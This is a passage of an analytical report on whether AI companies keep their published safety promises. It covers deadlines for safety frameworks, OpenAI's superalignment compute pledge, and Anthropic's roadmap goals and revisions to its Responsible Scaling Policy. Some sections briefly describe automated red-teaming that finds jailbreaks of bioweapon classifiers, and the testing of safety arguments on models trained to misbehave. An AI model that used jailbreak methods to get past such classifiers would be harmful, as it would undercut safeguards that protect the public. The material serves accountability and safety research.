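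Some of the safety policies that labs published on time were weak. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google DeepMind said that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories a few days after the deadline and concluded that ten had not fully met the pledge. It gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B-, and six companies an F. The ten include Meta and xAI, which had published something, so the count reflects the content of the policies as well as whether they were on time.

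In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria describe an ideal that the companies never promised to reach, so a fairer comparison may be with the 54% that a company would have earned by copying the best provision its peers had already adopted on each criterion. Stelling and colleagues disclose that their organization, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, which came third.

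Their more important finding for judging promises is that much of the wording is too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its promises. Many companies say that they "may consider" a step or will act "as appropriate". A company can therefore keep its promise to publish a framework even if outsiders can't check the promises in it.

### xAI's final framework

The draft that xAI published on February 10, 2025 also promised a revised version within three months. *TechCrunch* reported in May that the May 10 deadline had passed without any acknowledgment on the company's official channels. xAI released the final framework on August 20, 102 days late. That is close to the average delay of 3.5 months among the software products of the 1980s and 1990s.

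xAI's final framework also left out specific capability thresholds that the draft had included, according to Stelling and colleagues. In July, after missing its deadline but before publishing the final version, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. Although xAI had committed to sharing its evaluation results, it didn't publish Grok 4's model card, a document describing a model's abilities and test results, until August, alongside the framework.

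This sequence is consistent with xAI dropping the thresholds because its own model had crossed them. It is also consistent with xAI deciding that the thresholds were badly chosen, which is a common reason to revise a draft. A public explanation would have helped distinguish the two. The record supports calling the framework late and altered, but it doesn't show that xAI knew the May date was false when it gave it.

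### OpenAI's 20%

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on "superalignment", its name for keeping AI systems much smarter than people under control. It pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort over four years, and aimed to solve the core technical problems in that time. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder, and Jan Leike, a senior researcher, would lead the team.

Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, moving its work into other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Later that month, several unnamed people familiar with the team told *Fortune* that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and that it had never come close to receiving 20%.

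The team existed for only ten months of the four years. The pledge didn't say how OpenAI would spread the computing power over that time, so a slow start would have been consistent with its wording. Refusing requests and then closing the team is harder to reconcile with the pledge, although the original announcement also said that OpenAI expected many teams to contribute.

OpenAI later relied on that broader reading. At the end of July 2024, after a group of US senators asked whether OpenAI would honor the pledge, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". Unlike the original pledge, this version covers all safety work, including work OpenAI would need to do anyway to sell its products, such as filtering harmful requests. It also drops the words "secured to date", which had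 fixed the amount at 20% of the computing resources OpenAI had secured by mid-2023.

The second change could make the promise larger. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, 20% of the new total would be ten times the amount originally pledged. Altman didn't make clear in his post which total he meant, and he gave no figure for how much computing power safety work had received so far. OpenAI has altered the pledge, and outsiders can't verify whether it is keeping either version.

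The evidence that OpenAI made the promise in bad faith is weak. Sutskever was on the board at the time, and he and Leike presumably expected to receive the computing power. He lost his board seat that November after a failed attempt to remove Altman. The promise may have been sincere and failed because the people who wanted it lost influence.

OpenAI's four-year research goal isn't due until July 2027. OpenAI called it ambitious and said success wasn't guaranteed, so missing it would be more a failed forecast than a broken promise. OpenAI has disbanded the team, though, so it's hard to say who is now responsible for the goal.

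### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Media Manager

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on March 25, 2025, and opened it to free users within days without publishing a safety report. In the White House commitments, Google had promised to publish reports on significant new models, including safety test results. It published a six-page model card on April 16, three weeks after the release. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes this first attempt as light on details.

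Google told *TechCrunch* that the model was an "experimental" release and that a card would come when it became generally available. That happened in June, so by Google's account the card was early. The White House text doesn't say how soon a report must follow a release. But a safety report is most useful before or while people start using a model, and calling a release experimental doesn't reduce the number of people using it. If the report was due at release, Google was three weeks late, which is a short delay for an ordinary product.

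OpenAI's Media Manager is a less direct example because it concerned copyright more than safety. In May 2024, OpenAI announced that it was developing the tool to let artists and publishers identify their work and say whether OpenAI could train models on it. It aimed to have the tool in place "by 2025". In August 2024, a spokesperson said the tool was still in development. OpenAI hadn't released it by the start of 2025, or by the end of that year.

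Media Manager is the closest of these cases to classic vaporware, because OpenAI announced a named product with a date, and users were waiting for it. A former employee told *TechCrunch* that they couldn't remember anyone working on it. If nobody was, the tool resembles Ovation, the office suite that never existed, more than it resembles Windows. But the former employee may not have known about a small project elsewhere in the company, and OpenAI was facing copyright lawsuits that may have made any such tool legally awkward.

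### Three promises by Anthropic

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which require stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. The company defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and promised to define ASL-4 "by the time we reach ASL-3". It reached ASL-3 in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, after tests suggested the model might help novices build biological weapons. Obsolete pointed out that the policy then in force didn't define ASL-4.

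A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy did give capability thresholds for ASL-4. Those covered part of the original promise, which had also included tests to warn early that a model was approaching the level. Anthropic had changed the promise seven months before it fell due. It disclosed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy but not in its main list of revisions.

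At the same launch, Anthropic also kept its promise to strengthen safeguards for any model that reached ASL-3. It introduced them with Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before it had established that the model needed them.

Another Anthropic promise was that its Long-Term Benefit Trust would appoint three of the company's five directors by November 2024. *Time* reported this in May 2024, citing Anthropic's general counsel and incorporation documents. A year after that report, Anthropic's website listed only four directors, and Obsolete concluded that the trust appeared to have missed the deadline. Anthropic hadn't answered Obsolete's question about this when the article came out.

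### The cases together

| Promise | Due | Outcome | The lab's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen companies: publish a safety framework | February 10, 2025 | Ten on time, one of them with a draft; six not delivered, two of which published something narrower | Varies |
| xAI: publish a final framework | May 10, 2025 | Late by 102 days, and altered | None at the time |
| OpenAI: 20% of computing power for superalignment | July 2027 | Altered; amount cannot be verified | The pledge covers safety work across the company |
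| OpenAI: solve the core problems of superalignment | July 2027 | Not yet due; team disbanded | Other teams took over the work |
| Google: report on the safety of Gemini 2.5 Pro | No date given | Late by three weeks, if due at release | The release was experimental |
| OpenAI: Media Manager | "By 2025" | Not delivered | Still in development, as of August 2024 |
| Anthropic: define ASL-4 | On reaching ASL-3, May 2025 | Altered | The levels now work differently |
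| Anthropic: ASL-3 safeguards | On reaching ASL-3, May 2025 | On time | None needed |
| Anthropic: trust appoints three of five directors | November 2024 | Apparently late by at least six months | None by the time of publication |

Only one of the eight promises by individual labs was clearly kept on time, which looks far worse than the Seoul record. Most of the difference probably comes from how the cases were selected. The Seoul row includes every original signatory, whether or not it kept its commitment. The other cases are promises worded specifically enough to check, and they are well known largely because a reporter or campaigner noticed something missing. Even the promise that Anthropic kept comes from an article about another promise that the company had changed.

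The eight cases can show how promises fail, but not how often, because the press may cover broken promises more than kept ones. Suppose labs made 100 checkable promises and kept 80. If the press covered 10 of the 20 broken promises and 4 of the 80 kept ones, readers who relied on that coverage would think labs break 71% of their promises instead of 20%.

Some failures also go unnoticed, which creates a bias in the other direction. Almost a third of the corporate climate targets for 2020 disappeared without the company reporting an outcome, and nobody has compiled a similar list of the labs' promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessments of whether developers comply with their own frameworks remain limited, partly because little information is public and no standard external audit exists. A lapse would be especially hard to spot in the protection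 of model weights, where Wang and colleagues found the least public evidence.

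## Has Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap met its dates?

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap gives a fuller record of kept and broken promises than press coverage, though only for one company. The roadmap came out of the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy and is probably the closest thing to a product roadmap for safety. It sets target dates, and Anthropic logs changes to them. *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive, keeps the original wording of goals the company has completed, changed or dropped, often with a statement of how confident it was.

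Anthropic has set twelve goals so far and had closed seven of them by October 19, 2026. It met four of the seven as originally worded and by the original date. It achieved six of the seven in substance and only part of the other.

| Goal | Original date | Stated confidence | Revised date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on data retention | April 1, 2026 | High | None | Finished March 29 |
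| Choose and start one to three "moonshot" security projects | April 1, 2026 | High | None | Done by April 2 |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | July 1, 2026 | None stated | None | Published by June 10 |
| Complete the first phase of a high-security prototype | May 15, 2026 | None stated | September 30, 2026 | "Broadly" achieved, with little work on physical security |
| Build a prototype of provable inference | September 30, 2026 | None stated | None | Prototype built, under a looser description |
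| Uphold Claude's Constitution | October 1, 2026 | High for some parts, moderate for others | None, but reworded July 10 | Partly met, retired October 19 |
| Build a red-teaming method that matches the bug bounty | January 1, 2027 | Moderate | None | Completed October 6, 2026 |

### The spring and summer deadlines

The data-retention report addressed a conflict between privacy and safety in Anthropic's promise of "zero data retention" to many customers, which protects sensitive information but makes misuse harder to detect. Staff sent the report to the company's leaders three days before the deadline. The goal's second step was for Anthropic to either set a new goal within six weeks or announce that it wouldn't. On May 5 Anthropic said it wouldn't set one, because a major project on data retention was already under way and another deadline wouldn't help.

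The goal was therefore met, but outsiders no longer had a date to check. The work seems to have continued. According to *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026), Anthropic introduced a system in September that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse.

Anthropic announced the moonshot projects on April 2, the day after they were due. The log doesn't include the date work began, so the launch may have been on time or a day late, and it seems fair to count it as on time. In February the company had listed seven candidate projects. It chose one of them, the high-security prototype, and added an unlisted project, provable inference, which the goal's wording allowed.

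Anthropic published the framework for governments that fulfilled its policy goal at least three weeks before the deadline. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, reported on the published framework on June 10. The log makes the framework look a week late because Anthropic did not record the goal as fulfilled until July 8.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would require large developers to test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk, hire independent evaluators and publish a risk report at least every six months. It also sets out several ways for a government to block or deter the release of a dangerous model. The goal called for proposals to manage AI risks "globally", but Anthropic wrote the framework mainly for the US federal government. Anthropic says many of the principles apply more broadly and encourages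 other governments to adapt them.

A published proposal also doesn't show what a company asks for in private. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than a competing bill in Congress and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. The draft doesn't change the result for the July goal, but when Anthropic set that goal, it also said it would advocate for stronger rules as risks grew.

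### Two security prototypes

Anthropic moved the date of only one of the seven goals, the high-security prototype. Anthropic is using the project to explore how its main systems would work under extreme security, including networks isolated from the outside world. The first phase, due on May 15, was an inventory of the necessary components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines.

Ten days before that deadline, Anthropic postponed the phase to September 30. It said it had moved the resources to a broader effort to strengthen security, which it expected to improve safety more. By that account, the delay came from a choice between two safety projects rather than from work taking longer than planned. Outsiders will have little evidence on whether that was a good choice until the broader effort is due in July 2027.

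For almost three months, the roadmap's main text gave the new deadline as September 15. Anthropic later called this a typo, which is believable because the log on the same page had said September 30 from the start.

In October, Anthropic said it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. It had made the inventory and built test environments to measure how much the restrictions would slow people down. It had done little on physical security, which the project was supposed to include, though the description of the first phase didn't specifically require it. The phase was 138 days late, measured from the original date.

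The work may have changed Anthropic's plans. In May the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run some of its models in isolated environments "in the near future".

The other prototype was for provable inference, which means proving that a given output came from a specific set of model weights. The proof fails if the weights have been swapped or changed, so the prototype was meant to protect against an attacker who secretly alters a model after training. Anthropic says it built one that runs on its production systems and checks where outputs come from. During this work, it began signing all the text that its models process internally, which caught one harmless error.

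Anthropic then renamed the project "inference verification", explaining that there are several ways to be confident about where an output came from and that "provable" suggested too narrow an approach. But the original goal was a technique for "provably" signing outputs, and a high-confidence check may fall short of proof.

Anthropic has also built FlashProve, a system that does produce proofs. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), published on November 2, describes the system, which uses zkSNARKs, compact cryptographic proofs that a computation was done correctly. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that it adds 70 to 95 times the usual computation, so it probably isn't the prototype running on production systems. FlashProve may have been working by September 30, in which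 case Anthropic met the goal exactly as written. The strict count leaves this goal out because Anthropic published the system a month later.

*AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a research workshop, describes the goal as something Anthropic "has publicly committed to", which is stronger than Anthropic's own description of its roadmap goals. The report also notes that developers have their own reasons to want this technology, since it guards against tampering by insiders. Anthropic's incentive to deliver it was therefore more like the incentive to deliver an ordinary product than is true of many safety measures.

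### Red-teaming ahead of schedule

Anthropic's clearest success is in red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. The company uses automated filters, called classifiers, to stop its models from helping people make biological and chemical weapons. Its bug bounty pays outsiders who find "jailbreaks", or ways around these filters. The goal was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty participants combined.

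Anthropic tested its automated system against bounties that ran from April 20 to September 11, 2026. The test used eight questions from the bounties and three generations of classifiers, making 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of them and matched it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months. Anthropic completed the goal on October 6, almost three months early.

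This result is more convincing than a general statement of progress because Anthropic had chosen the test in February. It had said it would compare its findings with the bounty's and ask which were more substantial overall. The best submission each time is also a harder comparison than a typical participant.

The 24 comparisons are not fully independent, however, because they repeat the same eight questions with three classifiers, and a method that works well on a question with one classifier is likely to work with another. They also cover only biological weapons, while the goal mentioned chemical weapons too. Anthropic has promised a more detailed account, but its October description gave only the overall scores.

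### Claude's Constitution

Anthropic was least successful with its goal for Claude's Constitution, which describes the character and principles the company wants its models to have. Anthropic promised to keep the public version current, check its training data against the document, and test whether its models follow it. It also promised to use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and to test its own safety arguments thoroughly.

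In July, Anthropic changed one of these promises. It had originally promised to update the public Constitution within 90 days of relevant internal updates. Under the new wording, the 90 days start when Anthropic deploys a model trained on the updated version. If the company revised the document in January and deployed a model trained on it in April, the original wording would seem to require publication by April, and the new wording by July. Anthropic described the change as a clarification, but it probably gives the company more time.

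On October 19, eighteen days after the deadline, Anthropic retired the goal and reported mixed results. It had kept the public document up to date, reported alignment tests for all the models it assessed, and included interpretability evidence in all recent system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. It had tested its safety arguments on models trained to misbehave, but less extensively than planned.

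Anthropic had also checked a sample of its training data, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped doing the check routinely. A later rerun also flagged nothing. Stopping makes sense if the data was clean, but the goal was to look for problems that Claude could detect, and Claude could have missed some. Anthropic had promised "a systematic oversight process", which most readers would take to mean one that continued.

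### What is still pending

Five goals remain open. Three date from February, and Anthropic added the two policy goals in October.

| Goal | Due | What Anthropic says it will do |
|---|---|---|
| Policy proposal on embedded evaluators | December 15, 2026 | Publish a proposal on how governments can support outside evaluators' funding, access and independence |
| Automated attack investigations | January 1, 2027 | Build a system that investigates misuse with little or no human involvement, starting with cyberattacks on some of its products |
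| "Eyes on everything" | January 1, 2027 | Keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to look for threats in them |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | January 15, 2027 | Publish a proposal, or explain why it decided not to |
| "Leveling up across the board" | July 1, 2027 | Complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements |

The three February goals still have their original dates. The current dates match those Zvi Mowshowitz listed in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* shortly after the roadmap came out. In October, Anthropic broadened the security goal to include the physical security of its data centers and the security of its computing platforms.

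No December update to the roadmap had turned up by December 5. In late November, though, Anthropic's chief executive outlined legislation covering embedded evaluators and the pace of AI development, which overlaps with both policy goals (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic hasn't said that the essay fulfills either goal, and it has promised to address details such as funding for the evaluator goal.

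The January goals may also attract more attention than the earlier ones. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei might hold back Anthropic's next model for longer if the company's progress on safety and security isn't satisfactory by January.

### How the results compare with products

On the strict count, Anthropic met four of seven goals, or 57%, as originally worded and by the original date. These were the data-retention report, the project launches, the policy proposals and the red-teaming method. That is near the top of the 30% to 60% range for products from established technology firms.

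A stricter judge could reject the project launches because they may have been a day late, and the policy proposals because they focus on the United States. That would reduce the count to two out of seven. A more lenient judge could accept both of these and the inference prototype, for a total of five.

An on-time rate of five out of seven (71%) may be the fairest figure to compare with the product record, because the studies of software and disk drives mostly measured whether a product had shipped by its date, without checking every feature against the announcement. By that standard, the inference prototype was on time, and Anthropic did somewhat better than a typical technology firm.

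The lenient count includes every goal whose substance Anthropic achieved, even if it was late. This adds both prototypes, for a total of six out of seven (86%). Anthropic also did most of what it had promised for the seventh, the Constitution goal. By comparison, firms eventually deliver roughly 90% to 95% of the products they announce. The average delay across the six goals is 23 days, counting on-time goals as zero, while the product samples average between one and a half and three and a half months.

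Seven goals are too few to show that Anthropic is more reliable than other firms. A firm with a 45% chance of meeting each date would meet at least four about 39% of the time, and at least five about 15% of the time. The roadmap does make it less likely that safety goals with dates are mostly empty announcements. If Anthropic had only a 10% chance of meeting each goal, it would meet at least four less than 1% of the time.

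### Did confidence or difficulty predict success?

Anthropic met both goals in which it had high confidence and the red-teaming goal, in which it had moderate confidence. Its confidence in the Constitution goal varied by part and didn't predict the results well. It was only moderately confident about using interpretability, which succeeded. It was highly confident about the rest of its alignment testing, which seems to include the thorough testing of its safety arguments that it didn't finish. However, it had warned at the time that it would need to do much more of such testing.

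Anthropic stated no confidence level for the other three goals, one of which was the only goal it postponed. It also didn't define "high" or "moderate" confidence numerically. One success and one partial failure is about what we should expect whether moderate confidence means a 40%, 60% or 80% chance.

Difficulty was a slightly better guide to which goals Anthropic met on time. Four of the goals required it only to write or start something, and it met three of them on time. It postponed the other, the first phase of the high-security prototype, in favor of other security work, although that phase called only for an inventory and a preliminary analysis. The remaining three goals required Anthropic to build a working system or change how it trains and tests models. By the strict count it met only one of those, although it achieved two in substance. This fits the product record, where more innovative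 products tended to arrive later, but the gap between the easier and harder goals would almost vanish if the inference prototype counted as on time.

The easy goals also came first. Anthropic set the two April goals only six weeks before they were due, when it may already have started the work. The three remaining February goals all involve building systems or changing practices across the company, so its record could well get worse in 2027. But Anthropic finished the red-teaming goal earliest, even though it was a research problem whose progress the company had said would be hard to predict.

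None of the seven goals clearly required Anthropic to delay a model or turn away paying customers. Limiting zero data retention might have done so, but the company had promised only to produce a report and decide whether to set another goal. The roadmap's results so far are therefore weak evidence of whether Anthropic would keep a promise that cost it a lot of money.

### Anthropic as its own examiner

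Anthropic graded all of these results itself. Of the four strict successes, outsiders can fully inspect only the policy proposals. The data-retention report is internal, the full red-teaming results are unpublished, and the only evidence of when the moonshot projects started is Anthropic's own statement.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic grades itself honestly. It volunteered that it had neglected physical security and had tested its safety arguments less than it had intended, though few outsiders could have found out. In an October 2024 review of its safety policy, Anthropic also reported that it had finished a round of model tests three days late. However, part of its solution was to extend the time allowed between tests from three months to six, which it said would prevent rushed work.

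An honest self-assessment can still miss problems. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from its models as very low. It later found that its bioweapon filters had been off on platforms where contractors chat with its models to help train them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company then raised its February risk rating to low and said the discovery made other unknown problems more likely. Anthropic corrected the mistake publicly, but the original rating was too favorable because nobody had thought to examine those platforms.

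Outside review could catch some of these errors, but Anthropic's roadmap grades don't seem to get review comparable to that of its risk reports, which concern the risks from its models. METR has reviewed several of the risk reports, and Anthropic announced in October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request outside reviews of risk reports, though it hadn't done so for the August report, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

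Redactions will make some of the remaining goals harder to judge. A "strong majority" of a partly hidden list of security improvements could mean 60% or 90%. Anthropic could make the result easier to check without revealing the list, for instance by stating how many items are on it and asking an evaluator to confirm how many are complete.

Anthropic could also meet two of the goals just by explaining its decision. It completed the data-retention goal by announcing that it wouldn't set another one, and it can meet the January 15 goal on the pace of AI development by explaining why it has no proposal. Such goals are almost impossible to miss, so they should count as promises to report a decision, not to produce a policy. They are still useful because they keep a goal from being dropped without explanation, as many corporate climate targets were. So far, Anthropic has publicly accounted for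 every roadmap goal it has closed.

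## What happens to promises to stop when the condition is met?

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to stop work on a model that became too dangerous, and both have come close enough to that condition to test the promise. Anthropic withdrew its promise in February 2026, before any model had clearly met the condition. OpenAI partly kept its promise in August 2026, when it stopped some of the work on the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra.

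Promises to stop are hard to keep because nearly all of the burden comes at once, when a model meets the condition. Until then, the lab doesn't have to give up anything. When a lab promises a report or a prototype, by contrast, its staff do the work gradually, so little is left to do by the due date.

### How a sincere promise becomes one to break

Suppose a lab promises to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold before its safeguards are ready. If regulators, recruits and customers believe the promise, their goodwill is worth $60 million to the lab. A pause would cost $250 million, but the lab thinks there is only a 20% chance it will need one. The promise therefore costs $50 million on average, so it's worth making.

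Once a model crosses the threshold, only future costs matter, because the lab has already received its $60 million of goodwill. Pausing would cost $250 million. Breaking the promise has an expected cost of $150 million, after allowing for the chance that nobody detects the breach, so the lab breaks it. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent, because making it was the lab's best choice at first but keeping it no longer is. This can happen even if the lab made the promise sincerely and nothing afterward surprised it.

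Listeners who can work this out won't believe the promise, so the lab gets no goodwill from it. If a law forced the lab to pause, people would believe the promise, and the lab would be $10 million better off.

The lab can also rewrite the promise before a model reaches the threshold. Suppose rewriting it would draw criticism that costs the lab $40 million, while breaking it after the threshold is crossed would cost $150 million. If the chance of crossing the threshold is 20%, leaving the promise alone costs $30 million on average, which is less than rewriting it. Once the chance rises above about 27%, rewriting is cheaper. We should therefore expect labs to rewrite these promises as their models approach the thresholds, and seldom to break them outright.

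A lab breaks its promise if a model meets the condition and the lab carries on. If the lab announces a change to the promise beforehand, it disappoints people who relied on the old wording, but they can at least object or make other plans. A lab can also keep the promise but change a definition in it, so that a model no longer meets the condition or the required safeguards become easier to provide. Outsiders are least likely to notice this, because the promise looks the same and the lab can truthfully say it kept it.

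### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic has revised its RSP eight times. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and other company records show how the rules about stopping changed.

| Version | Date | Changes that affect when Anthropic would stop, or what it must do first |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promise to pause if safeguards aren't ready, except in an extreme emergency |
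| 2.0 | October 2024 | Wider exception for rivals' behavior; one trigger for stronger safeguards removed, another added |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No more promise to define the next safety level in advance; new threshold for helping state weapons programs |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrower security standard for the third safety level |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No general promise to pause; promises to delay in two situations that depend on rivals |
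| 3.1 | April 2026 | Statement that Anthropic may still pause; clearer threshold for automated AI research |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrower threshold for automated AI research |

The promise to pause always had an exception. According to GovAI, the 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The 2024 version had a much broader exception, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the risk.

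In October 2024 Anthropic also reviewed its first year under the policy and reported four lapses. One was the set of tests it finished three days late, after which it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It had also replaced the tasks specified for testing a model's autonomy without updating the policy, and in certain tests it hadn't used some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In one area, its tests weren't designed to establish the required safety margin, which meant showing that a model would stay below a threshold even after a sixfold increase in scale.

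Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and few outsiders would have discovered them. But it loosened two of the four rules. It replaced the sixfold margin with a more general requirement because nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence. That's a good reason to drop a rule, but it also means the company made a promise in 2023 without knowing how to keep it.

The same revision changed what would trigger stronger safeguards. Under the first policy, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have needed ASL-3 safeguards. From October 2024, that ability would lead only to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research, so the revision didn't only loosen requirements.

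Anthropic dropped its promise to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3 in version 2.1 of its policy, dated March 31, 2025, according to the changelog. When Obsolete asked about the promise in May 2025, a spokesperson pointed to the October 2024 revision. That answer implied that the change came seven months before Anthropic activated ASL-3, but the gap was less than two months. Anthropic explained that dangerous capabilities don't fall into neat levels, and it promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic revised the promise before it was due and published a reason, but gave very little notice.

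On May 14, 2025, eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard already didn't require protection against theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The change extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and anyone compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting around a model's filters, and that few employees would be capable of stealing a model.

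The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it when it wrote the standard. It activated ASL-3 on time, but under a definition it had narrowed the week before. The timing suggests that the company expected to miss the broader standard, or at least didn't want to argue about whether it had met that standard. Of all the changes to the RSP, this is the clearest case of meeting a promise by changing a definition. Anthropic disclosed the change, but someone who knew only that ASL-3 was in force would have missed it.

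### The end of the promise to pause

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, hadn't crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to make the case it had promised about the model's risks. On February 24, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the threshold and the general promise to pause.

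We would expect this pattern from the example above, in which a lab rewrites its promise as the condition approaches. But the sabotage risk report that Anthropic published the same day did address the subject, covering some of the same material as the case Anthropic would have had to make.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic justified the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers "would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic added that this situation hadn't yet arisen, so by its own account it withdrew the promise to stop before it had to keep it.

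Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave much the same reason when he spoke of competitors "blazing ahead". Besides worrying about the pressure to conclude that models were below the thresholds, Karnofsky thought, according to GovAI, that sufficient regulation was unlikely and that no one could currently meet the strictest standard for protecting models from theft.

These are serious reasons, but the argument about rivals wasn't new. Anthropic had written an exception for a reckless competitor into its first policy and widened it a year later. By 2026, the likelihood of a pause and what Anthropic stood to lose from one had probably changed more than anyone's understanding of the problem. The promise had stood for 29 months by then, and people who took it as binding had presumably trusted the company more because of it.

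Anthropic still promises to delay "highly capable" models in two situations. These are models that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

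If Anthropic is level with two other labs and one of them has weak safeguards, it hasn't promised to delay, because it has no lead and can't say that all its competitors are careful. A close race with at least one careless competitor is when people would most want a lab to stop, and it is also the situation that led Anthropic to rewrite the policy. Anthropic does promise that if it goes ahead with a high-risk model partly because rivals pose similar risks, it will publish its comparison of those risks and get approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

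### Changes to the thresholds since February

The remaining promises to delay depend on the definition of "highly capable", which Anthropic has revised twice. Version 3.0 set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the overall rate of progress. In April Anthropic chose the overall rate, which is harder to reach because doubling researchers' output doesn't necessarily double how fast models improve.

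The July revision dealt with a case in which AI does a great deal of the work but overall progress doesn't accelerate. Suppose AI advances by 10 units a year but would have slowed to 4 without help from AI models. The models have made progress two and a half times as fast as it would have been without them. Under the July wording, this doesn't cross the threshold, because the overall rate is no higher than before.

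Anthropic says the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady rate might simply continue. That aim is coherent, but it means AI could take over much of AI research without triggering either promise to delay. Under the current wording, Anthropic's models would also meet the threshold if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

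The May change made the weapons threshold harder to meet in one way and easier in another. In February, the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" expert teams build weapons far deadlier than COVID-19. Now a model has to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, but the weapon need only be about as deadly as COVID-19. It's unclear which version a model would reach first.

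Anthropic logged all these changes and gave reasons for the important ones, so they don't look like an attempt to deceive. But the company has a commercial interest in where the thresholds lie, and it keeps adjusting them while its models approach them. It admits that the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A promise that depends on such a threshold is weak even if the company intends to keep it.

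### Was Anthropic right to withdraw the promise?

In GovAI's assessment, which gives both sides, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund worried mainly that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. Pausing would have been a credible signal of danger, since a company wouldn't give up that much revenue over a risk it didn't take seriously. A risk report that called the danger unacceptable and then justified the release would probably get less attention.

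They also feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Some people had lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe the promise was binding despite the exception.

Williams and Freund replied to some of these objections. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so they believed it gave up little by dropping the promise. They argued that honoring the promise would have made the company fall behind, while keeping it and then using the exception would have given the company a reason to play down how much risk it was adding. They thought dropping the promise openly was better than either, and they ended up with a more favorable view than they had started with.

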